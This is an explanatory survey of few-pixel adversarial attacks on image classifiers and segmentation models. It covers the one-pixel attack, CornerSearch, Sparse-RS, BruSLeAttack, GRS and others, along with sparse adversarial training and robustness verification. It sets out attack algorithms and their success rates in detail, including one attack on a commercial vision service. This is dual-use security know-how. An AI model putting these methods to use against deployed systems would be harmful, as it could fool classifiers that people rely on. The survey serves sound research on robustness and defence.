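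Suppose the three chosen members put their pixels in columns 10, 20 and 14. The child's pixel goes in column 10 + 0.5 × (20 − 14) = 13, and the row and colour values follow the same rule. The steps are large at first because the candidates differ widely, and they shrink as the population gathers around a few good candidates. The paper prints a plus sign inside the brackets where the standard formula has a minus. This is almost certainly a misprint, since a plus would double the average coordinate in every generation.

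Su and colleagues ran most of their tests on Kaggle's version of the CIFAR-10 test set, which includes rotated, clipped and blurred images and some with random bad pixels. They attacked 500 images per network, once for each of the nine wrong classes, and counted an untargeted success if any of the nine runs worked. They later repeated the test on the original CIFAR-10 images. The table gives the untargeted success rates for one pixel, or 0.1% of the image, with no amplitude cap:

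| | All-convolutional network | Network in Network | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential evolution, Kaggle images | 68.71% | 72.85% | 63.53% |
| Random pixels and colours, Kaggle images | 49.70% | 41.72% | 15.57% |
| Differential evolution, original images | 22.60% | 35.20% | 31.40% |

The original images give a better idea of how often one pixel is enough than the Kaggle images, whose figures are usually quoted. Success rates were 32 to 46 points lower on the original images, which Su and colleagues attribute to the networks' higher accuracy and confidence on cleaner images. The Kaggle runs also included images that the networks already misclassified, but that could explain only about 15 points of the difference. Counting nine targeted runs as one untargeted attack doesn't seem to matter much either. On the original images, that method gave 22.67% for the all-convolutional network,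 almost the same as a direct untargeted attack. Su and colleagues' conclusion that one pixel is enough for most natural images therefore fits only the Kaggle set.

The random baseline is harder to interpret because the paper gives its size as 100 tries per image in one place and 80,000 evaluations in another. Either way, many of the Kaggle images must already have been close to a decision boundary.

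Changing three pixels (0.3% of the image) raised the success rate on Kaggle images to 86.53%, and changing five (0.5%) gave 86.34%. Both results are for the all-convolutional network according to the text, but the five-pixel result is for Network in Network according to the table's caption. A difference in networks might explain why the two extra pixels didn't help. On ImageNet, changing one pixel of a 227 by 227 image (about 0.002%) fooled AlexNet on 16.04% of 150 test images.

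### How one pixel affects the output

Two of the three authors followed up with an analysis of how such a small change gets through a deep network. Vargas and Su (2019), in *Understanding the One-pixel Attack*, compared the feature maps (the grids of values that each convolutional layer produces) for the original and altered images. For layer $i$ they computed

$$PM_i = \max_k \left( FM_{i,k} - FM^{\text{adv}}_{i,k} \right)$$

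where $k$ runs over the layer's filters. They call the result a propagation map.

In a successful attack on a ResNet, the difference caused by changing one pixel began as a small spot and grew until it strongly affected more than a quarter of the last layer's map. Some spreading is inevitable, since each convolution mixes a pixel with its neighbours, and spreading doesn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. In one failed attack, the difference almost vanished by the last layer. In another, it spread at least as strongly as in the successful attack and cut the network's confidence from 99% to 52% without changing the label. In a third, it spread in a similar way, but confidence fell by only one percentage point. On average, 318 successful attacks and 682 failed ones produced similar maps, although the failed changes tended to be further from the centre of the image. One pixel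 can therefore affect the whole last layer, but the maps don't explain why only some pixels flip the label.

Vargas and Su took every successful attack from 5,000 CIFAR-10 images and made the same change at one of the eight adjacent pixels instead. The shifted change still worked 33.1% of the time on LeNet, a small early network, and 31.3% of the time on ResNet, compared with 4.9% and 3.1% at a random pixel. They conclude that the vulnerable unit is a receptive field, the patch of image that feeds one neuron, rather than a single pixel. The results fit that conclusion, but about two thirds of the shifted changes failed, so the exact position still matters. Nearby pixels work often enough to help differential evolution when it moves a candidate by a pixel or two.

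### The one-pixel literature since 2017

Morshed and colleagues reviewed 32 studies of one-pixel attacks and defences, published between 2017 and 2026. Differential evolution still dominates, although some newer attacks use saliency to narrow the search or generate small programs that choose which pixels to test. They call the field "conceptually rich but methodologically uneven", and criticise its narrow range of datasets, overuse of toy benchmarks and inconsistent measures of success. The reliance on small images is especially important because each pixel is a much larger share of the picture.

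The review's count of duplicates probably includes papers that the team rejected for other reasons. It reports finding 3,929 records in three databases and removing 3,647 duplicates, which leaves 282. But Scopus alone supplied 657 records, so most of those would otherwise have to be duplicates of each other. The search also required the phrase "one-pixel attack" or "single-pixel attack", so it would miss much of the work on attacks that change several pixels, where faster methods have largely replaced differential evolution.

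### CornerSearch: test every pixel, then combine

Su and colleagues' attack used an average of 12,400 to 20,000 evaluations on the three Kaggle CIFAR-10 networks. Testing all 1,024 pixels with each of the eight extreme colours takes only 8,192 evaluations. CornerSearch, Croce and Hein's query-based attack, begins with this test and is named after the corners of the colour cube, where the extreme colours lie.

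If one of these changes flips the label, the attack stops. If not, it ranks them by how much each one moved the scores towards a wrong class, with a separate ranking for each class and one for any error at all. It then draws combinations of $k$ changes from the top $N$ in a ranking, choosing the change in place $i$ with probability

$$P(i) = \frac{2N - 2i + 1}{N^2}$$

With $N = 100$, the attack is 199 times as likely to draw the first change as the last. It starts by combining two changes and increases the number of changes, $k$, until a combination succeeds or $k$ reaches a limit, which Croce and Hein set at 50 for CIFAR-10.

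Against a Network in Network model, CornerSearch succeeded on 99.56% of CIFAR-10 images and changed 2.75 pixels on average. On 224 by 224 images grouped into nine broad classes, it succeeded on 93.26% and changed a median of 50 pixels (0.1%). That was about half as many as SparseFool changed, but CornerSearch took around 55 times as long.

CornerSearch measures every change on the unaltered image, so the tests are independent and can run in large batches, and the search can't get stuck because of a poor early choice. However, the ranking ignores interactions. Two changes that each lower the margin may have little effect together, and only testing the pair can reveal this. The larger problem is the number of queries, since the first phase alone takes 401,408 on a 224 by 224 image.

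### Sparse-RS: random swaps

Sparse-RS, an attack by Croce and colleagues, searches over sets of pixels rather than testing pixels individually. For a budget of $k$ pixels, it picks $k$ at random and gives each a random extreme colour. In each round it restores a few of these pixels to their original colours and recolours the same number of new ones, keeping the swap only if the loss falls. For an untargeted attack, the loss is the margin.

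Sparse-RS swaps fewer pixels per round as the attack proceeds, on a fixed schedule. With the ImageNet settings for an untargeted attack, it swaps 15% of the changed pixels per round at first, 7.5% after 50 rounds and 1.5% after 8,000. With a budget of 50 pixels, that is seven or eight pixels at the start and one by the end. Large swaps quickly find a fairly good set of pixels, and small swaps then improve it while keeping most of it intact.

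Random search suits this problem because it doesn't need a convex set of permitted changes. It builds every candidate with exactly $k$ changed pixels, so it never needs to project back to the budget, the step that causes PGD₀ so much trouble. Croce and colleagues also tested a version of PGD₀ that estimates gradients from queries. With 50 pixels and a limit of 10,000 queries, it fooled a VGG network on 49.1% of ImageNet images, while Sparse-RS fooled it on 97.6%. Sparse-RS even beat the white-box version of PGD₀, producing an error rate about 11 percentage points higher on the same network. This result reflects the weakness of PGD₀ as much as the strength of random search, since Sparse-PGD later made much better use of the same gradients.

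In Sparse-RS, a pixel that stays in the support keeps its colour. If the attack finds a good position but gives it a bad colour, it has to drop the pixel and, by chance, pick it again later with a better colour. It also doesn't use failed swaps to guide later ones, so it may repeat them.

### BruSLeAttack: remember which pixels matter

Vo, Abbasnejad and Ranasinghe (2024), in *BruSLeAttack*, address both weaknesses. Before the search starts, their attack draws a complete image $x'$ of random extreme colours. A mask $u$ of zeros and ones then decides which pixels come from it:

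$$\tilde x = u\,x' + (1-u)\,x$$

Each pixel now has one possible new colour instead of eight, so the attack only has to search for the mask. The random colour may be a poor choice for a given pixel, but a large image has thousands of other pixels to try.

The attack also keeps a probability for each pixel, which it updates after every query. If a swap takes a pixel out and the loss rises, that pixel was probably helping the attack, so the attack becomes more likely to keep it in later rounds. The updates are Bayesian and start from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard prior over sets of probabilities. When choosing new pixels, the attack favours those whose random colour differs most from the original. As in Sparse-RS, the number of swaps falls over time.

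Vo and colleagues report higher success rates than Sparse-RS with up to 10,000 queries, and they also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service. In one targeted example, it took 80 changed pixels (0.16%) to make a ResNet-50 classify a minibus as a warplane, and 220 (about 0.4%) to make a vision transformer do the same, though a single image is weak evidence of which type of network is harder to fool.

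### Learned and greedy searches

RFPAR (Song, Ko and Jung, 2025, *Amnesia as a Catalyst for Enhancing Black Box Pixel Attacks*) trains a small neural network during the attack to propose pixels. The network takes the image as input and outputs distributions over positions and colours. On ImageNet, the attack samples about two pixels at a time from these distributions and sets each colour channel to zero or its maximum. The reward is the drop in the correct class's probability, plus 1 if the label flips, and the attack stores the image with the best reward so far. When the reward stops improving, RFPAR resets the network and its memory and starts again from the stored image, so changes build up from one cycle to the next. Song and colleagues added the reset to stop the network from settling on one kind of change.

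RFPAR fooled a ResNeXt-50 on 95.3% of ImageNet images with an average of 442 queries, and a ViT-B transformer on 64.1% with an average of 613. The reported L0 counts, 138 and 211, are probably channel values rather than pixels, because the same table gives the one-pixel method a count of 15, which would match five pixels with three channels each. Song and colleagues claim to outperform the state of the art, but their main ImageNet comparison omits Sparse-RS and BruSLeAttack. They make a stronger case for object detection, where few sparse query-based attacks exist. On 1920 by 1200 driving images, RFPAR changed about 0.1% of the pixels and made a detector miss more than 90% of the objects it had previously found.

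*GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) returns to testing pixels one by one, but in a better order. It first ranks the pixels by the gradients of a surrogate, a separate model that the attacker controls. For each pixel in that order, it tries all eight combinations of raising or lowering the three channels and keeps the best result. It accounts for interactions between changes because it tests each one on the image as altered so far, rather than on the original image as CornerSearch does. It can work with or without an amplitude cap.

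One full pass over a CIFAR-10 image takes 8,192 queries, the same as the first phase of CornerSearch, so on large images the attack depends on the surrogate to put useful pixels early in the list. Wang and colleagues found that a surrogate hardened against attacks orders the pixels better than an ordinary one. They also stress that the loss can never rise and that the search converges, though only to a point where changing any single pixel no longer helps. A different pair of pixels might still do better.

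### Strokes instead of scattered pixels

*STROKE* searches over thin rectangles, or strokes, instead of individual pixels. Each stroke has a position, angle, length, width and colour. For untargeted attacks on ImageNet models, strokes are 24 pixels long and one or two pixels wide. The attack adds them one at a time, choosing the best of 25 random proposals for each. Once the altered area reaches a threshold, the attack stops adding strokes and tries to improve the existing ones by removing one and testing 25 replacements. The threshold applies to the batch average, so individual images can exceed it.

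With a nominal 1% of the image (about 500 pixels) to change and at most 10,000 queries, *STROKE* fooled VGG-16 on 100% of images and a ViT-B/16 transformer on 95.8%. The version of Sparse-RS that places one square patch reached 92.4% and 86.2%. In targeted attacks, *STROKE* reached 71.8% on VGG-16, compared with 27.6% for IMPACT, an evolutionary attack that shapes irregular patches, but IMPACT did better on ResNet-50, with 38.4% against 31.8%. In a test at 2% of the image, *STROKE* took 0.22 seconds per image and IMPACT took 22.53.

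The main comparisons in *STROKE* are with patches, though, and scattered pixels are a tougher standard. The table below sets it beside attacks that can place pixels anywhere. All the results are for ImageNet, with no amplitude cap:

| Attack | Network | Pixels changed | Query limit | Success | Mean queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-RS | ResNet-50 | 50 (0.1%) | 10,000 | 94.6% | 1,176 |
| Sparse-RS | ResNet-50 | 150 (0.3%) | 10,000 | 100% | 359 |
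| RFPAR | ResNeXt-50 | at least 46 on average | 100 cycles | 95.3% | 442 |
| *STROKE* | ResNet-50 | about 500 (1%) | 10,000 | 92.8% | 1,469 |
| Sparse-RS, targeted | ResNet-50 | 150 (0.3%) | 100,000 | 95.6% | 14,470 |
| *STROKE*, targeted | ResNet-50 | about 500 (1%) | 10,000 | 31.8% | 8,183 |

Scattered pixels do better than strokes while covering about a tenth of the area. The test images and network weights differ between the two, but probably not enough to reverse the result. Strokes have the advantage of looking like ordinary scratches or marks, and someone could in principle draw them.

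The number of queries needed varies widely between images. With 50 pixels, Sparse-RS needed a median of 150 queries on ResNet-50 but a mean of 1,176, because a minority of difficult images accounted for most of the queries. Raising the limit to 150 pixels cut the median to 49, so attacks on half the images succeeded within a few dozen random swaps.

### When only the label is visible

*SegPAR* (Song, Go and colleagues, 2026) describes the two main label-only methods, which both start from an image that already fools the model. The Pointwise attack restores pixels to their original values one at a time and keeps each restoration if the model still misclassifies the image. SparseEvo, an earlier attack by the BruSLeAttack team, evolves a population of masks that record which pixels still differ from the original.

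The main disadvantage of label-only attacks is that they need more queries than score-based ones. With enough queries, they can be almost as sparse. In Croce and Hein's CIFAR-10 test, the label-only Pointwise attack, run from ten starting points, succeeded on every image with a median of three changed pixels, compared with two for the score-based CornerSearch.

*SegPAR* is a label-only attack on semantic segmentation, where a model labels every pixel of a scene as road, car, person and so on. Even a label-only attacker gets gradual feedback here, because the output is a map of labels and the attacker can count how many have changed. *SegPAR* adapts RFPAR to segmentation by searching the region of each class separately, so that the attack doesn't use all its queries on one easy area. Its reward is the number of labels that have become wrong minus the number that have returned to the original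 prediction.

Song, Go and their colleagues attacked a DeepLabv3 model on street scenes, using about 1,000 queries per image. They measured the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over the classes, where 1 is perfect. *SegPAR* reduced the overlap from 0.798 to 0.101 by changing 3.33% of the pixels. SparseEvo reduced it to 0.228 by changing 5.43%, and the Pointwise attack reduced it to 0.433 by changing 5.72%. These attacks change a far larger share of the pixels than attacks on classifiers do, because the attacker has to change labels all over the image instead of just one. SETR, a segmentation model built on a transformer, was more resistant. *SegPAR* reduced its overlap only from 0.780 to 0.481 while changing 3.89% of the pixels.

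## How often few-pixel attacks succeed on ordinary and hardened image classifiers

An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier gets almost every image wrong when an attacker can change 10 pixels (1% of the image) by any amount. The best classifiers trained to resist attacks get more than half of the images right even when the attacker can change 20 pixels. A model's robust accuracy is the share of images it classifies correctly under attack. Any measured value is an upper limit, because a stronger attack might fool the model on more images.

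### Why one attack is not enough

Zhong and Liu built sparse-AutoAttack to make weak tests less likely. It runs Sparse-PGD twice, once with the unprojected gradient and once with the projected one, and then runs the query-based Sparse-RS. Each attack gets 10,000 iterations per image and runs only on images that the earlier attacks failed to break. The model is counted as robust on an image only if all three attacks fail.

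The attacks fail in different places, as the tests in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* show. The figures below are the percentages of images that each attack left correctly classified, with no amplitude cap:

| Classifier | Pixels changed | Sparse-PGD, projected | Sparse-PGD, unprojected | Sparse-RS | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50, ImageNet | 50 (0.1%) | 3.7 | 21.9 | 5.3 | 2.6 |
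| XCiT transformer hardened against dense noise, ImageNet | 50 (0.1%) | 30.5 | 33.3 | 40.3 | 28.4 |
| sAT, CIFAR-10 | 20 (2.0%) | 75.4 | 75.0 | 35.2 | 35.2 |
| sTRADES, CIFAR-10 | 20 (2.0%) | 84.0 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 |

sAT and sTRADES are models that Zhong and Liu trained against Sparse-PGD itself. Anyone who tested them with Sparse-PGD alone would conclude that they withstand 20 changed pixels on 75 to 84% of images. Sparse-RS, which uses no gradients at all, cuts that to between 35 and 61%. This is gradient masking: training has made the gradient a poor guide to the damaging pixels without removing all of those pixels.

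Zhong and Liu used an older defence, training a classifier against PGD₀. It still classified 56.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under a 20-pixel PGD₀ attack, but only 2.4% under sparse-AutoAttack.

### Sparse attacks as local search

Sparse-PGD and Sparse-RS both repeatedly propose a new set of pixels and colours, then decide whether to move to it. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss*, a November 2026 paper, calls this a local search and argues that each attack gets a different step wrong. Sparse-PGD uses the gradient to choose its proposals but accepts every one, even if the margin gets worse. Sparse-RS accepts only improvements but chooses its proposals without using the gradient. The paper's own attack, gradient-guided random search (GRS), uses the gradient to choose proposals and the measured loss to decide whether to accept them.

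The gradient can mislead a sparse attack because it describes the effect of a slight change to a pixel, while an uncapped attack may take a pixel from black to white. Suppose the margin changes by $-v + 1.5v^2$ when a pixel brightens by $v$. The gradient at the start is −1, which predicts that a full change of 1 will lower the margin by 1, but the margin rises by 0.5. A change of one third would have lowered it slightly.

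The paper bounds this error. Let $g_i$ be the gradient at pixel $i$, let $C$ be the number of colour channels, and let $\lambda_i$ limit how fast the gradient changes as the pixel's colour moves. If the attack changes that pixel by $v$, the true change in the margin, $\Delta m$, satisfies

$$|\Delta m - \langle g_i, v\rangle| \le \frac{\lambda_i C}{2}$$

The gradient can change by at most $\lambda_i$ times the distance a pixel moves, and a pixel with $C$ channels can move at most $\sqrt{C}$. The first-order estimate of the gain can therefore be off by at most $\lambda_i C/2$, where the half comes from averaging the gradient's change along the way. Changing a pixel is certain to help only if its first-order gain exceeds this bound. Capping the change at 8 out of 255, instead of allowing the full range, shrinks the predicted gain for one pixel about 32-fold but the error bound about 1,000-fold,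 which is why the same gradients work so much better for dense attacks.

Networks with the common ReLU activation have kinks, so the bound holds only piecewise. The paper tests its predictions by stopping searches partway, trying every possible added pixel, and measuring how well the predicted change in the margin correlates with the real one. On nine hardened CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, a public collection, the correlation was 0.10 to 0.28. On ImageNet it was between −0.21 and 0.04. On sAT and sTRADES it was −0.29 and −0.13, so the gradient was misleading there.

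### Seventy million steps or three hundred

The paper uses a simplified case to examine how much an acceptance rule can do when the gradient carries no information. An image has 1,024 pixels, and the attacker may change 20. Fifty of the pixels are helpful, and changing any one of them lowers the margin by the same amount. The attack succeeds once its set of changed pixels includes ten of them.

A search that accepts every proposal, with nothing to steer it, is just drawing sets of 20 pixels. The chance that one set contains at least ten helpful pixels is at most

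$$\binom{20}{10}\left(\frac{50}{1024}\right)^{10} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-8}$$

which means roughly $7 \times 10^7$ steps for one success.

Now let the search swap one pixel at a time and keep only improvements. If the set already holds $j$ helpful pixels, a random swap improves it when it drops an unhelpful pixel and adds a helpful one:

$$p_j = \frac{20-j}{20} \cdot \frac{50-j}{1004}$$

The first helpful pixel takes about 20 steps to find and the tenth about 45, so finding all ten takes about 300. Like the first search, the second has no guidance about which changes will help, but it keeps all the progress it makes.

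The model favors the greedy search because every helpful pixel produces measurable progress as soon as it enters the set. On real networks, the effect of a swap closely matched the combined effects of its addition and its removal measured separately, with correlations of 0.95 to 1.00. This supports the model for one swap at a time, but it doesn't establish that the effects of ten helpful pixels found one by one would add up as closely.

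### The five rules of GRS

The measurements led to five rules:

1. **Accept a move only if the true loss improves.** This rule matters most by a wide margin. When the paper let GRS accept everything, as Sparse-PGD does, 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more of the images survived.
2. **Follow the gradient loosely when adding pixels.** GRS standardises the first-order gains to scores $z_i$ with mean 0 and variance 1, and draws pixel $i$ with probability proportional to $e^{z_i/T}$. With $T = 4$, a pixel two standard deviations above the mean is 1.6 times as likely as an average one. With $T = 1$ it would be 7.4 times as likely. The looser setting works better because the top of the ranking is unreliable. On two hardened ImageNet models, the pixels in the top 0.1% promised to lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 and raised it by 0.02 to 0.05.
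3. **Follow it more closely when removing them.** The gradient is much better at estimating what a pixel already in the set contributes. On the hardened ImageNet models, the rank correlation with the truth was 0.63 to 0.65 for removals and 0.06 to 0.12 for additions, so GRS uses $T = 1$ here.
4. **Set a new pixel's colour from the signs of the gradient, and leave it alone.** Each channel goes to zero or full. On the RobustBench CIFAR-10 models this picked the best of the eight extreme colours in 26 to 36% of cases, where chance would give 12.5%.
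5. **Do not propose a pixel again until a move succeeds.** The gradient stays the same until then, so the search would otherwise keep returning to the same few favourites. Dropping this rule cost GRS 4.0 points on sTRADES and 1.1 to 2.0 points on three hardened ImageNet networks.

GRS reduces the number of pixels it swaps per step on the same kind of schedule as Sparse-RS. With a budget of 20, it starts at 16 and ends at one.

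The paper compared GRS with the sparse-AutoAttack ensemble in 18 main settings. GRS was significantly stronger in eight, and it was stronger or within one percentage point in 17. In the other setting, a CIFAR-10 model, GRS left 6.4% of images unbroken and the ensemble left 4.7%. On CIFAR-10, GRS ran 3.7 to 5.0 times faster than the three attacks run in full. GRS can replace the ensemble for most purposes, but using both breaks more images than using either alone.

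On sTRADES, the gradient-based rankings run in the wrong direction for both additions and removals, and the colours chosen from the gradient are no better than chance. It remains unexplained why GRS still beat Sparse-RS there by 3.4 points, and why removing any of the gradient-based parts made it worse.

### Robust accuracy at each budget

The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, in percent, first under sparse-AutoAttack and then under GRS. Neither attack limits how much a pixel can change. For the hardened models, the GRS results at 5, 10, 15 and 30 pixels come from an earlier version that lacked rules 3 and 5 but performed about equally well on CIFAR-10.

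| Classifier | 5 pixels (0.5%) | 10 pixels (1.0%) | 15 pixels (1.5%) | 20 pixels (2.0%) | 30 pixels (2.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.7 / 6.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | – | – | – |
| Hardened against small changes to every value | 44.3 / 45.2 | 23.6 / 22.5 | 10.8 / 9.5 | 6.3 / 4.6 | 0.7 / 0.4 |
| Hardened against changes of limited Euclidean size | 59.7 / 59.6 | 31.3 / 32.1 | 13.2 / 14.3 | 4.7 / 6.4 | 0.0 / 0.5 |
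| sAT | 72.9 / 71.2 | 59.2 / 57.3 | 47.2 / 45.9 | 35.2 / 34.8 | 19.5 / 19.7 |
| sTRADES | – | – | – | 61.3 / 58.0 | – |

When an attack changes five pixels, models hardened against dense noise still classify around half of the images correctly, compared with about 6% for the ordinary model. This protection is gone by 30 pixels. The same model can therefore look fairly robust or completely broken, depending on the pixel budget tested.

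On ImageNet the budgets are far smaller as a share of the image:

| Classifier | 20 pixels (0.04%) | 50 pixels (0.1%) | 100 pixels (0.2%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 17.6 / 17.2 | 2.6 / 3.3 | 0.3 / 0.9 |
| Hardened ResNet-18 (Salman) | 11.4 / 10.5 | 4.2 / 4.0 | 1.3 / 1.3 |
| Hardened ResNet-50 (Salman) | 19.1 / 20.3 | 7.6 / 7.7 | 3.7 / 3.0 |
| Hardened ResNet-50 (Wong) | 16.9 / 16.9 | 7.6 / 6.7 | 4.6 / 3.4 |
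| Hardened XCiT-S12 transformer | 46.1 / 44.6 | 28.4 / 26.4 | 14.7 / 14.5 |

All four hardened models were trained against dense noise, which hardly helped the convolutional ones. When attacks changed 20 pixels, the two hardened ResNet-50s did about as well as the ordinary one. The transformer stands out, but it is only one model, and it differs from the others in training recipe as well as architecture. On CIFAR-10, a hardened XCiT transformer correctly classified only 8.5% of images under GRS with 20 pixels, in the middle of the range for hardened convolutional networks.

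These numbers will probably keep falling. Running the earlier version of GRS for 23,000 steps instead of 10,000 brought sTRADES down to 55.3%, so even the best figure in the CIFAR-10 table depends partly on how long the attack ran.

### Training on sparse attacks

The most effective practical defence is adversarial training. For each batch, an attack changes the images to raise the model's loss, and the training step then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the changed images. Zhong and Liu use 20 iterations of Sparse-PGD as the attack. Their sAT method trains on the attacked images directly, while sTRADES trains on clean images and adds a penalty when the model's predictions for the clean and attacked copies differ.

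They adapted the attack in three ways. They chose the projected or unprojected gradient at random for each batch, which takes less computation than running both. They reset the pixel scores after ten idle iterations instead of three, since a 20-step search is too short for frequent resets. They also trained with a larger budget than they used for testing, 120 pixels instead of 20 on CIFAR-10.

The table gives their CIFAR-10 results under sparse-AutoAttack with 20 pixels and no cap. Where they tested several models of one type, it gives the range.

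| What the model trained on | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 93.9 | 0.0 |
| Dense changes of at most 8 out of 255 (four models) | 84.6–92.4 | 5.3–6.7 |
| Changes of limited Euclidean size (four models) | 89.8–95.2 | 4.9–14.1 |
| Changes with a limited L1 norm (two models) | 76.2–80.7 | 16.8–16.9 |
| PGD₀ attacks (two models) | 77.5–90.0 | 2.4–4.5 |
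| Sparse-PGD attacks, sAT | 84.5 | 36.2 |
| Sparse-PGD attacks, sTRADES | 89.8 | 61.7 |

sTRADES gives up about four points of ordinary accuracy for a robust accuracy of 61.7%, which is a good trade by the standards of this field. On larger images the cost was smaller still. With 200 pixels changed (0.4%), an sAT model for 100 ImageNet classes kept 61.2% of images and an ordinary one kept none, and the sAT model was even slightly more accurate on unaltered images (86.2% against 83.0%, on a sample of 500). On German traffic signs resized to 224 by 224, sAT kept 85.4% with 600 pixels changed (1.2%), and the ordinary model kept 0.3%.

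These tests cover an attacker who knows the defence, because Sparse-PGD and GRS attack the trained model with full access to its weights. But adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness, and its benefits don't carry over well to other shapes of change. The sTRADES model still classified 61.7% of images correctly when the attacker could alter 20 scattered pixels, but only 26.7% when the attacker could alter one 5 by 5 patch, or 25 pixels. A model trained on such patches classified 55.9% correctly under the patch attack.

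Zhong and Liu attribute the poor performance of gradient attacks on these models to the nonconvex budget, because projecting back onto the budget after each step moves the attack in a direction the gradient did not indicate. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* instead attributes it to accepting every step. The second explanation has better evidence. GRS proposes only sets that respect the budget, so it needs no projection, yet it left 87.2% of images unbroken on sTRADES when it accepted every proposal, compared with 58.0% when it accepted only improvements.

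### Why one-step training collapses

Training with 20 attack steps per batch is slow. On CIFAR-10, sTRADES took five and a half hours on one GPU. Researchers often speed up training against dense attacks by using a single attack step. But for sparse attacks, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) found in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* that cutting from 20 steps to one reduced robust accuracy from 61.7% to 31.0% for sTRADES and from 36.2% to 0.0% for sAT.

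The cause is catastrophic overfitting, where the model learns to resist only the weak one-step attack it trains on. One sAT model correctly classified 77.5% of unaltered images and 90.4% of images altered by that attack, but sparse-AutoAttack still fooled it on every image.

When dense training fails, the cause is usually the size of the change, and testing the attack at smaller sizes reveals the failure. Zhong and colleagues ran this test on three models trained with the one-step sparse attack. Accuracy never fell more than 8.4 points below its level on unaltered images, whereas sparse-AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of all three models to zero. They conclude that the single step picks the wrong pixels, so adjusting how much each pixel changes can't fix the problem. Standard remedies from dense training, which mostly adjust the size of the change, helped little.

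Sparse training also has an unusually rough loss surface. The loss for an image depends on the worst change within the budget, and a tiny adjustment to the weights can make a completely different set of pixels the worst one. If $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$ are the worst changes for weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, the gradients of the adversarial loss $\mathcal{L}_\epsilon$ satisfy

$$\|\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\epsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_\epsilon(\theta_2)\| \le A\,\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + B\,\|\delta_1 - \delta_2\| + D$$

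where $A$, $B$ and $D$ are constants that depend on the network. The first term vanishes as the two sets of weights approach each other. The second need not, because the worst changes can stay far apart, and then the training gradient can jump. For the 120-pixel budget, two changes can be about 27 apart in Euclidean distance on the 0-to-1 scale. For dense changes of at most 8 out of 255, the limit is about 3.5.

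Zhong and colleagues smooth the loss in two ways. The model trains on a weighted mixture of the clean and the attacked loss,

$$(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}(x) + \alpha \max_{\delta} \mathcal{L}(x+\delta),$$

which scales down the part that jumps. They also use soft labels. Instead of demanding 100% confidence in the correct class, the target includes a running average of the model's own earlier predictions. Soft labels seem to matter more. With one-step sAT as the starting point, the mixed loss alone reached a robust accuracy of 2.6%, and soft labels alone reached 29.3%.

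One-step sTRADES with soft labels and random noise on the training images reached 63.0% accuracy under attack after 50 minutes of training. It trains faster than the original 20-step sTRADES and is slightly more accurate under attack, but accuracy on unaltered images fell from 89.8% to 82.5%. The same additions raised the accuracy of 20-step sTRADES under attack to 65.5% and lowered its accuracy on unaltered images to 82.2%.

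The smoothed models also show much less gradient masking. The fast model still classified 65.4% of images correctly under Sparse-RS and 67.2 to 67.7% under the two versions of Sparse-PGD, a gap of about 2 points, compared with 20 or more for the original sTRADES. That makes the 63.0% more believable than a figure based on one attack. The later GRS attack lowered the score of the original sTRADES, so it may also lower the smoothed models' scores by a few points.

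### Proofs that no few-pixel change will work

An early way to get a guarantee was randomised ablation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in 2020. The classifier looks at many copies of the image, each with all but a small random selection of pixels blanked out, and takes a vote. An attacker who changes a few pixels can influence only the copies in which at least one of them is visible. If each copy shows 50 of 1,024 pixels, five changed pixels appear in about 22% of copies:

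$$1 - \binom{1019}{50}\Big/\binom{1024}{50} \approx 0.22$$

At worst, each of those votes could move from the leading class to its rival, so a lead of more than 44 percentage points is safe. The guarantee holds however much the attacker knows, but it is statistical because the method samples the copies. It applies only to the voting classifier, which has to recognise images from 5% of their pixels and so loses a lot of accuracy on any task that depends on detail.

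Verification tries to prove that no change of up to $k$ pixels alters an existing network's classification. It does not reduce accuracy, since it does not change the network. The difficulty is the number of pixel sets to check. Calzone, an early exact verifier, checks larger blocks of pixels that each cover many small sets. For example, the four pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8 form six pairs, and the three blocks {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} cover them all. If the classification stays the same when every pixel in a block varies freely, it also stays the same for every smaller set in that block. If the check fails, Calzone splits the block, and it passes the smallest blocks to an exact solver.

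*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) reports that Calzone often failed to finish within five hours when checking robustness to changes in five pixels. Its own verifier, CoVerD, keeps Calzone's basic approach but allows blocks of different sizes and estimates in advance which cover will take the least time.

Letting a whole block of pixels vary overestimates the possible damage when the attacker may change only a few of them. *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) removed much of this overestimate. Verifiers replace the network with linear bounds, and the worst change to a linear function from altering $t$ pixels is the sum of the $t$ largest contributions. Suppose four pixels in a block could lower the margin by 0.9, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, and the attacker may change two.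 Letting the whole block vary gives a possible loss of 1.6, while the correct figure is 1.2.

They also showed that the smallest convex set containing every $t$-pixel change is the overlap of the box of legal pixel values with a stretched version of an L1 ball. The stretched ball alone is a poor substitute for this overlap, even though the two have almost the same volume in high dimensions. Its worst case is $t$ times the largest single contribution, or 1.8 in the example, which is even looser than the box's bound. Using the exact bound made CoVerD 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest problems.

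FocusBranch, the November 2026 verifier by Deng and colleagues, drops the requirement that a block contain all of the changed pixels. It can fix a single pixel and check whether the network is safe if that pixel and any four others change. For a 28 by 28 image, 784 of these checks cover all of the trillions of possible sets of five pixels. When the bound for one pixel is too weak, the method fixes a second pixel and checks again, which concentrates the computation around the sensitive parts of the image. It first samples some cases to decide how many pixels to fix initially.

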